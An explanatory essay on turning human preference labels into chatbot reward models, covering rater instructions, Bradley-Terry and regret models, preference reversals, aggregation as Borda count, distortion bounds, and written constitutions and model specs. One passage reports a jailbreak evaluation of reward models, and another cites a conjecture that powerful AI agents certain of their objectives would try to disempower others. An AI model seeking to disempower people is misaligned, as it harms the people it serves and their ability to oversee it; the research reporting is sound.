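Maya can choose only between the answers on her screen. She may think a good answer would first ask how long the problem has lasted, but if neither answer does, her label can't record this. For example, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used a language model to write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions, then collected comparisons between those answers. If all five answers to an instruction lacked some good quality, no one could reward it by comparing them.

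The instructions also shape her choice. Bansal and colleagues told raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, as well as their own subjective judgement. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives more detailed guidelines for comparing research reports, listing good and bad signs for each quality.

Even detailed instructions may conflict. If Maya has to be helpful, she may prefer the sleep tips, but if she has to avoid harm, she may prefer the advice to see a doctor, because poor sleep can be a symptom of illness. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that raters have to interpret such principles and decide which takes priority in each case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion" and concludes that two existing datasets allowed too much of it.

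Developers then decide how much of her reply to keep. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes raters who scored each answer from 1 to 5 and then chose one of five options, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". To compare models, the developers merged "much better" with "slightly better" and calculated

win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

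A model that narrowly wins 50 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 40 badly therefore has a win rate of 55%, although a user might prefer the other model, which wins by more. The developers found that using all five options didn't change how their models ranked. They kept the extra options because they made raters more confident in their answers.

### Turning labels into rewards

According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly interpret such comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

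P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The same formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

log [ P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A) ] = r(A) − r(B)

This is the formula from Joe's choice between tea and coffee, with β set to 1. If raters prefer A three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference in reward is ln 3, or about 1.10. Developers train the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices raters made.

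The formula assumes that a single number can represent how good each answer is. Suppose raters prefer A to B three times out of four, and prefer B to C equally often. The two differences in score add up to 2.20, so raters should prefer A to C nine times out of ten. But real raters might prefer A to B because A is more accurate and B to C because B is kinder, and then find A and C hard to compare.

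It also assumes that only the two rewards affect the odds, so the wording of the question and the order of the answers shouldn't matter. It treats a 75% share the same whether every rater hesitates or three quarters of them firmly disagree with the rest.

The basic form of the formula does not allow for ties, so Bansal and colleagues dropped every "equal" label before training. Their training labels came from another language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which compared each pair of answers in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, they recorded a tie. This was a sensible check for bias, but about 47% of the comparisons ended up as ties and so were not used to train the reward model. Dropping them discarded information, because a tie suggests that two answers are about equally good.

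### Reward so far and regret

Raters sometimes compare short clips of behaviour instead of written answers, especially in robotics and games. Most researchers then apply the same formula to each clip's *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards earned during the clip and does not account for where the clip ends.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step earns a reward of −1. In one clip, it moves two steps closer. In another, it drives two steps into a dead end and ends up seven steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so a formula based on partial return predicts that raters will pick each one half the time, but most people would prefer the first.

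Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using *regret* instead. (Knox had also led the review of reward functions for self-driving cars.) If each move always has the same result, a clip's regret is

V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the best total reward available from a position onwards. V is −5 where the van starts and −3 after two good steps, so the first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The dead end leaves the van at −7, so the second clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If raters judge clips by regret, the formula predicts that they will prefer the first about 98% of the time.

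A system that assumed the labellers judged by partial return would misread these labels. It would conclude that the two steps into the dead end were worse in themselves, rather than worse because of the drive back. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of mistake.

Labels based on partial return can also leave the goal undetermined. If the reward for every step rises by 2, from −1 to 1, both of the van's clips gain 4 and the comparison between them doesn't change, but the van now gets the most reward by never arriving. The same thing happened on the small board when the reward for an ordinary square became positive. Knox and colleagues proved that this problem can arise in any task where some routes to the end are longer than others, however many labels the system has.

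They found another problem with gambles. Suppose a safe choice pays 0 and a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking because it pays 0.5 on average. If the prize falls to 9, the average becomes −0.5 and the safe choice is better. But a rater who always picks the better outcome will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. Her labels would be identical, so nobody could tell from them whether the gamble was worth taking. Occasional mistakes would reveal how large the differences between outcomes were, as Joe's did.

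In tasks that involve chance, regret measures how far a decision falls short of the best one available at the time, ignoring luck. A rater who judged by regret would prefer taking the first gamble even when it lost. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based labels would always be enough to identify the best policies. However, the rater has to recognise a good decision, which may be difficult in an unfamiliar task.

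Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid to find out how people judge clips. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 on most steps. They then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people and tested how well each formula predicted them.

| Formula | Average error (lower is better) | Roughly the probability it gave to people's actual choices |
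|---|---|---|
| tossing a coin | 0.69 | 50% |
| partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret formula predicted people's choices better than the partial return formula, but both left most of the variation unexplained. With roughly 20 to 90 labels, the regret formula more often produced a reward that led to near-perfect driving, while with several hundred, both formulas always did. Some of the labels came from a second round of collection that the researchers ran only to help the partial return formula. Without those labels, that formula had led to driving that was worse than random.

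The choice between the two formulas matters less for most chatbots, because raters usually judge a single reply. It could matter more when raters judge long conversations, or AI agents that take many actions before anyone sees the result.

### Training raters to fit the formula

Developers can also try to close the gap by changing how raters answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. The researchers showed some raters the partial return or regret of each clip, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the wording of the question for the rest. Each experiment had a control group.

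| What the researchers changed | Raters per group | Answers moved towards partial return? | Answers moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| showed the number for each clip | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| taught raters to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | yes | no |
| reworded the question | 9 | slightly | no clear change |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements based on partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a later experiment with random tunnels, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped this wording would make raters count lucky and unlucky results, but the only clear shift was towards regret, which ignores luck. So wording can change the labels in ways the designer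 doesn't intend.

Most of the changes also improved the rewards the system learned. One exception was the group that learned to calculate partial return, whose answers fitted the formula much better but produced rewards that led to worse driving than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return leaving the goal undetermined. Getting raters to follow a formula therefore helps only if the resulting answers contain enough information about what the raters want.

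The researchers say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could check this in the game because they had told everyone what each outcome was worth. With a chatbot, nobody knows the true reward, so this is much harder to check. Maya may pick the sleep tips if the developers ask which answer would help the user most tonight, but the doctor if they ask which answer shows better judgement. She could be honest both times, but her labels would train different chatbots.

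Researchers cannot fairly be blamed for influencing raters, since every question has to be worded somehow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting more than one kind of label. For example, raters can judge that winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing and that buying a ticket is an unwise decision. A system could use both kinds of label if it were given the question that produced each one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people changed their answers when they thought these would train an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Developers therefore also have to decide what to tell raters about the purpose of the task.

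### When the form of the question changes the answer

Psychologists knew about this problem long before chatbots. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews experiments in which logically equivalent ways of asking about a preference gave systematically different answers. One of the best known took place in a Las Vegas casino and used two bets:

- **The safer bet:** an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
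- **The long shot:** a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when the researchers asked players for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Slovic explains that people who set a price tend to start from the prize and adjust downwards too little, while people who choose pay more attention to the chance of winning.

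The effect also appears in public policy. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. A government would therefore adopt a different policy depending on which survey it relied on.

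Some economists suspected that the experiments were at fault. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections and designed a study to address them, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decision repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent. People who rate chatbot answers don't usually get this kind of correction, because they don't lose money if they choose one answer but give the other a higher score.

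Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences while answering, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar. On this view, a better question might not uncover Maya's real preference, because she may have had none until someone asked. He cites a proposal that survey designers see themselves as architects who help people build a defensible view, not as archaeologists who dig up an existing one. This gives designers more responsibility, since they can no longer justify a question by saying that it only measures what people want.

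Bansal and colleagues looked for similar effects in judgements of chatbot answers. People scored individual answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers separately collected direct comparisons of the same answers. The scores and comparisons agreed for only 40.6% of 500 pairs, not much more than the 33% or so expected if the two were unrelated. In most of the mismatches, though, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs.

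Ordinary disagreement may account for much of this. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others and found that they matched 62.7% of the time, counting a tie called by only one side as half a match. Scored the same way, the two formats agree 63.1% of the time. The comparison is rough, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's opinion, but changing the format seems to have made about as much difference as changing the rater. The pairs on which the formats disagreed also tended to be close in quality, so the format probably matters less when one answer is clearly better.

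The format had a larger effect on which training method looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of an older model, training on comparisons raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, while training on scores raised it to 39.2%. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 percentage points. Comparisons therefore looked like much better training data only when people also evaluated the answers by comparing them.

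In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that people agreed more when they compared items than when they scored them from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from 2.30 for the harshest rater to 3.65 for the most generous. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Comparing two items avoids these differences in how people use the scale, because a generous rater is generous to both. But a comparison alone doesn't show whether both items are excellent or both are terrible.

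Developers who use an AI system to rate answers face similar choices. *AIR* (2025) describes prompts that ask a model to score one answer alone, score two together, or explain the differences between two answers before scoring them.

### Which labels to discard

Inconsistent labels give developers a reason to clean their data, but cleaning requires a standard for what counts as a bad label. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, reasoning that this person had misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention. This was reasonable because they had told everyone that hitting a sheep cost 50. A team studying people's own values might remove some of the values it wanted to learn if it excluded anyone with a surprising preference.

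In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether a person's response expresses any preference before combining it with others. In one dataset, a chatbot replied to "Hello" with an ordinary greeting, and the same person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This person is unlikely to have had strong and changing views about the greeting.

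In another dataset, people scored how harmful various requests were from 0 to 100. The researchers picked three pairs of requests they considered equivalent and found that a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Carelessness may explain some of these cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that some people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent.

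Removing the least consistent raters to improve the data would have changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests in this dataset. It would also have made the standard stricter, because the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. This may be an improvement if the other raters were guessing. But someone who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter might keep some raters just because they are strict. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering leads to better reward models.

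They don't think developers should abandon human feedback. People probably have stable preferences in the many comparisons that involve a clear difference in quality. Even when a rater's answers depend on the situation, they may contain useful information. For instance, a chatbot gave a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West was a good role model, and one person scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and both reactions may have been sincere.

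A gentler alternative is to have uncertain pairs labelled again. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, raters could mark their confidence as low, medium or high, and the researchers sent low-confidence pairs back for another label. This may correct some mistakes, but if Maya is unsure because the sleep tips and the doctor's appointment both seem reasonable, a second label may only replace a real doubt with a more confident answer.

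### Building a clickbait filter

Armstrong uses a more ordinary project to show how such judgements accumulate. Suppose a social media company wants to show its users less clickbait. The programmers collect some examples and measure how people interact with them. They train a neural network to find other posts that get similar reactions, label the clear cases it finds, and train it again. After a few rounds, they deploy the filter and occasionally check its decisions. They might also inspect the network and remove apparent errors.

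This could well work. However, clickbait is roughly something people are likely to click on but wouldn't, on reflection, want to see. Clicks can establish the first part but not the second, just as Ana's suppers couldn't show whether she wanted the biscuits or merely failed to resist them.

The programmers therefore have to rely on their own view of readers at every stage. If they include a post headlined "You won't believe what this actor looks like now" among the first examples, they have already assumed that people who click on it will regret doing so. When the network finds a similar post about a footballer, they have to decide whether football fans would regret clicking on it too. They stop training when the results look right to them, and they use the same judgement to check the finished filter.

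Debugging the filter can add assumptions too, as it could with Ana's robot. Armstrong compares the clickbait filter with an image classifier that has learned to look for human arms when identifying dumbbells. Removing the arms is uncontroversial because everyone knows an arm isn't part of a dumbbell. Suppose the programmers find that their filter penalises any post about celebrities. One programmer might remove this rule as an obvious error, while another might keep it because she thinks nobody is glad to have read celebrity gossip. Each would probably describe the decision as debugging, but they disagree about what readers want.

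The company could rely less on the programmers' guesses by asking readers directly, perhaps with a button that says "I'm glad I saw this". But the company would still have to choose the wording, whether to ask immediately or a week later, and what to do when readers say they regret a type of post but keep opening it.

Armstrong considers it largely valid for programmers to use their own assumptions, because people instinctively interpret one another in much the same way. He argues that, compared with an agent that made random assumptions, all humans are practically the same. He also says that relying on programmers' assumptions may be the only way to proceed until someone solves the general problem. One reader compared the approach to a jury, which brings in ordinary people's judgement because written law only approximates what people think is right.

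This is a good defence against the worry that the filter's idea of clickbait will be completely alien to its users. It is weaker against smaller differences, because the programmers' assumptions have to match the users', and people who are very similar by Armstrong's standard can still disagree about gossip or football.

People's sense of what others want is a collection of evolved shortcuts, not a single neat concept, so Armstrong expects a filter based on it to go wrong on new kinds of posts. Programmers will then have to correct it, adding further assumptions each time. He also wants them to look for cases where their assumptions differ from their users', which is easier if they know they are making assumptions. For example, a team that considers horoscopes worthless might label them all as clickbait without discussion, even though many readers look for their horoscope every morning and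 would miss it.

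## Whose judgement counts: combining raters and writing principles

A company that asked its users about clickbait would still need a way to combine their answers, because some readers would miss their morning horoscope and others would prefer not to see it. Chatbot developers have the same problem with the labels they collect. They decide who rates and how much each opinion counts, and both decisions can change what the finished chatbot says. Written principles let developers rely less on raters, but somebody has to write the principles, and a person or a model has to interpret them.

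### A grant that most students don't need

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company whose chatbot helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This saves most students a little reading, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

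Suppose that 60% of the customers are well off. Answer A, which leaves out the grant, is worth 1 to them, and answer B, which explains it, is worth 0. For the other 40%, B is worth 10 and A is worth 0. The average values are

A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

so B does far more good on average. But if every student picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a difference in reward of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 in A's favour. Another million labels wouldn't help, because a label doesn't record how much the choice mattered to the person who made it.

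The company could change the result by choosing different raters. If just over half of them came from low-income families, B would win. But B benefits students more on average as long as more than one in eleven needs the grant. Even a panel that matched the customers exactly would produce a chatbot that leaves the grant out, and it would give no say to students who never became customers.

Mistakes would help a little, as they did with Joe's tea. If the students followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the well-off ones would pick A only 73% of the time, while the others would almost always pick B. A would then win 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model would score B higher. But if A were worth 3 to the well-off students instead of 1, A would win 57% of the comparisons, even though B would still be worth more on average (4 versus 1.8). Raising the grant's value from 10 to 1,000 would hardly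 change the labels, because the students who need it already pick B almost every time.

Standards other than average benefit are also defensible. Averaging assumes that one student's 10 means the same as another's, and that a large gain for a few people can outweigh small losses for many. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. For example, a rater who desperately wanted the chatbot to praise his political party could outweigh several who mildly preferred a neutral answer. Giving each rater's preference equal weight limits his influence, but it also ignores how much the student needs the grant.

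### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model can't see. A student's income is one example. Others are the day of the week, a rater's random errors, and the criterion that developers told the rater to use. They proved that when there is hidden context, training a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula amounts to holding an election by *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

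BC(a) = average over the possible answers b of P(a preferred to b)

The reward model ranks the answers in exactly this order. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores.

Borda count is a simple majority vote when there are only two answers, but with three it can overrule the majority. Suppose the company adds answer C, which mentions the grant in one vague line. The well-off students rank the answers A, B, C, and the others rank them B, C, A.

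| Answer | Average share of comparisons won, honest labels | The same, if the well-off students claim to prefer C to B |
|---|---|---|
| A (no grant) | 60% | 60% |
| B (explains the grant) | 70% | 40% |
| C (one vague line) | 20% | 50% |

With honest labels, B now comes first, although 60% of students prefer A to either of the others. Nobody prefers C to B, but some students prefer C to A, so B wins more of its comparisons with C than A does. Adding C happens to help the students who need the grant, but adding a different answer could have hurt them. Whoever decides which answers to compare therefore has some control over which one wins.

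The last column shows how raters could take advantage of this. If the well-off students misreport their second choice, A wins again. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count has this weakness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters may have an incentive to lie about their preferences. But to lie effectively, raters would need to know roughly how the others were voting, and many may not care enough about the chatbot to try.

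The learned ranking does match average benefit when, roughly, people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer. The grant breaks this condition because students disagree about it far more than about, say, essay tips. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the average-benefit ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data, because different benefits can produce the same labels. If the grant were worth only 0.1 to low-income students, they would still prefer B and the labels would not change, but A would now be better on average, at 0.6 to B's 0.04.

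Developers can also create hidden context by combining labels based on different criteria. In one public dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these labels and tested them on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both.

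They then trained models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. Judging each answer by the very bottom of its range reduced the jailbreak figure to 13% for one version, with little change in how accurately it judged helpfulness. The ranges are useful for finding disagreements that nobody recorded. But judging by the bottom of the range also combines people's judgements in a way that gives most weight to whoever likes an answer least.

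### How much a vote can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss can get. They define a training method's *distortion* as

(highest average benefit that was possible) / (average benefit that the method achieves)

for whichever group of users makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 5 means that some group of users would get only a fifth of the benefit they could have had. In the model, each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user. Users choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with their own values, and β again measures how consistently they choose.

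If each user provides one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 5 when β is 10. The proof relies on a small group with strong feelings. Suppose 9% of users value one answer, X, at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 91% value X at 0 and each of the others at 0.02. The minority almost always picks X. The majority barely cares, so it picks X 45% of the time. These two effects cancel out, and X wins half of its comparisons, as every other answer does. The labels therefore give no clue which answer is X, although it is worth about five times as much on average as any of the others.

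Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still holds if each user compares several pairs, which might let a method identify the people who keep choosing X. Their result covers any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to all the others, including the standard methods.

The limit gets worse as people choose more consistently, because they make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how strong a preference is.

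Gölz and colleagues compare reinforcement learning from human feedback with Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. They also consider the usual case, where developers limit how far training can move the chatbot from the original model.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on change (for large β) | Distortion with a limit on change |
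|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about β/2, the best possible | about β/2 |
| Standard human feedback | between about β and about β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential case works roughly like this. Nearly everyone loves answer c and slightly prefers a to b, while a tiny minority likes b best. Most of the comparisons involve c. Because of the minority, b beats c a little more often than a does, so the reward model scores b above a. If the original model hardly ever writes c and training can't change that by much, the chatbot must choose between a and b, and learns to write b.

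This example works only if the compared answers are very different from those the original model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training could be when they match, so a developer who compares the model's own typical answers may be safer. The bounds also describe the worst possible group of users rather than a typical one. Still, the same problem affects public leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes, so the top chatbot may be less useful on average than one ranked lower.

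### Objectives that leave some questions open

These methods all try to rank every answer. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a complete ranking. One of his examples is software that helps a health service allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money.

He draws on impossibility theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. The simplest one involves four principles that most people find attractive. Suppose that a million people have a welfare of 100, and that this is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Now make three changes:

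1. Raise the million to 101 and add a very large number of people with a welfare of 1. Everyone who was there before gains, and the new lives are worth living, so this doesn't seem worse.
2. Replace this population with one of the same size in which everyone has a welfare of 2. If the added group was large enough, this seems at least as good, because it removes an enormous inequality.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is clearly better.

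The final population is therefore better than the original million. But a life at 3 is still barely worth living, so by the first assumption the original million is at least as good as the final population. No scoring rule can satisfy all four principles, because the final population would have to score both higher and no higher than the original.

Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid this conflict. The people who provide the labels hold the same conflicting principles, and a reward model that gives every outcome a single score has to violate at least one of them. Some philosophers give up a principle, for instance by agreeing that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for developers to choose which principle to drop while there is so much disagreement.

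He proposes objectives that can return "cannot say" for some comparisons, which means giving up the completeness condition that a single reward requires. He proved that at least two of the comparisons in a circle like the one above must be uncertain. If only one were, the others would determine its answer. A system could also give the probability that one outcome is better than another. In a circle of n comparisons, at least one principle must then have at least a 1/n chance of being violated, which is 25% in this example.

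Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives would nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents uncertain of their objectives would do so only if the others threatened a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof of either claim.

An uncertain system still needs a way to respond when two patients need the same appointment. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random or looking harder for a better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. Each is also a value choice, since doing nothing, for example, leaves both patients without the appointment. But uncertainty helps in practice, because people can see which decisions the objective leaves open and prepare for them.

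### From a principle to a label

Developers can replace some of their raters with written principles and an AI judge. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI, which *C3AI* (2025) describes as a way for a model to supervise itself using principles that people provide. In the labelling stage, the judge receives a user's question, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Developers then train a reward model on the judge's picks, much as they would on a person's.

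Like Maya with the user who had been sleeping badly, the judge may pick one answer when the principle is to be helpful and the other when it is to avoid harm. A team that used both principles would have to decide how often to use each. If it didn't give the reward model the principle behind each label, the labels would have the same kind of hidden context as those in the dataset that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness.

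It also matters how specific the principles are. *C3AI* cites earlier work in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to produce a fairly harmless assistant, while specific principles were better at controlling the details of its behaviour. A general principle is easier to agree on, but it leaves more of the decision to the judge.

### Where the principles come from

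In January 2026, Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* presents it as the company's own vision for Claude's values and behaviour. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank answers. According to Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's constitution*, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, and several Claude models contributed. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who doubts that idealisation can give people an authoritative standard, wrote significant parts of it.

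More than a dozen outside reviewers also read the constitution. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that they included a California judge, a Vatican official and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Zittrain noted that Anthropic has been open that the document is not a legal constitution with authority "flowing from the governed". The reviewers could advise, but the document still expresses Anthropic's vision.

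OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues note that Anthropic's constitution is addressed primarily to Claude, whereas OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI also argues that no model, however clever, could work out the right behaviour from a short goal such as "be helpful and safe", because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another.

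OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules rank highest. They come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's other instructions rank next, followed by those of developers who build products on its models, then those of users, and finally guidelines that the context can override. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing by default.

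OpenAI reorganised the Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The division of authority looks much the same as before. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits that remain.

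The update also leaves more for the model to infer about each user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants help comparing job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes this assumption visible and lets the person correct it. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules on the grounds that style should depend on each user's preferences.

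OpenAI says that if the model decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality very broadly. Letting users direct most of the model's work reduces this problem, but OpenAI still decides which matters users can't control, partly with its own interests in mind. One of the three main goals in the 2025 Spec is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. In its 2026 explanation, OpenAI keeps the goal of maintaining its "license to operate" and adds that the goals should help resolve cases where the rest of the Spec is ambiguous.

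### What the public has been able to change

Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating humanity's wishes would have included everyone alive. Real attempts at public input have been more modest. In Huang, Siddarth and colleagues' *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public suggested rules for how an AI should behave and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select rules, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and describes this as a step towards more democratic alignment.

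The public's votes changed the content of that constitution, but the researchers had considerable influence over its wording. Suppose participants approve one rule that an AI should not take sides and another that it should correct false claims. If a researcher combines them as "be balanced and accurate", the judge has to decide what to do when one political party makes more false claims than the other. The researcher could settle this by putting accuracy first, but the participants may never have voted on that priority.

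*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also points out that such a process is a kind of majority rule. If the students from the earlier example voted on a rule that the chatbot should mention grants, it would fail by 60% to 40%. A process that gave minorities a veto, or asked people how much each rule mattered to them, would protect the students who needed the grant, but the organisers would have to choose that process before anybody voted.

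OpenAI has used a similar exercise to revise the Spec, which it had already written. Its *Model Release Notes* attribute several of the September 2025 changes to a public process called Collective Alignment. The company describes these changes as improvements to the sections on safety boundaries and truthfulness, along with clearer language about confidential messages. The public had some influence over particular passages, but OpenAI kept control of the whole document.

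### When principles conflict

Even principles that everyone accepts can conflict. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* draws a comparison with law, as does OpenAI when it says that a written constitution can't anticipate every case and needs something like case law to go with it. OpenAI directly addresses the conflict between honesty and warmth by saying that the model should be polite but shouldn't tell white lies. If a nervous beginner asks whether her bad poem is any good, the model shouldn't call it wonderful, but that rule doesn't settle whether it should begin with the clumsy rhymes or the one good line.

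*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for such cases by generating more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to put one value ahead of another, then collecting responses from twelve leading models. It found principles that contradicted each other, principles too vague to distinguish a better response from a worse one, and wording that models interpreted differently.

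Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed most. The researchers therefore recommend using disagreement to find passages that need rewriting. This seems sensible, though disagreement doesn't prove that a passage is badly drafted. It could also arise because companies train their models differently, and the study found that different model families consistently favoured different values. The method could also miss vague principles, because twelve models that learned from similar text could all interpret one in the same way.

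Adding examples, an obvious remedy, may not help much if the examples are easy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October version have answers that several considerations already support. Such examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do when the considerations conflict.

### Can people inspect the judgement?

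*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that written principles are more transparent than human feedback, because the public can read and debate them, whereas crowdworkers' choices are opaque. There is much truth in this. In one example in OpenAI's Spec, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. A doctor who treats lung cancer may object, and she can point to the passage she wants changed. If OpenAI had taught the same behaviour through thousands of human ratings, she might never have known that anyone had made the decision.

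But a principle doesn't produce labels until a person or a model applies it. Raters had to interpret their instructions, and handing the work to an AI judge moves that interpretation into the judge's network. Two judges could read the same sentence about avoiding harm and pick different answers for the user who can't sleep. Chatbots trained on their labels would then behave differently even though the published text was identical. The judge also learned what "harm" means from human writing and earlier training, so the opinions of previous raters may still affect its decisions.

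One advantage of an AI judge over a crowd of raters is that researchers can query it as often as they like. They can give it the same pair of answers a thousand times, change one word of the principle, or swap in a different judge, and count how many labels change. If swapping judges changes 2% of the labels, the constitution probably determines most of them, unless both judges share the same bias. If it changes 30%, anyone who wants to know which values the chatbot learned would have to study the judge as well as the constitution.

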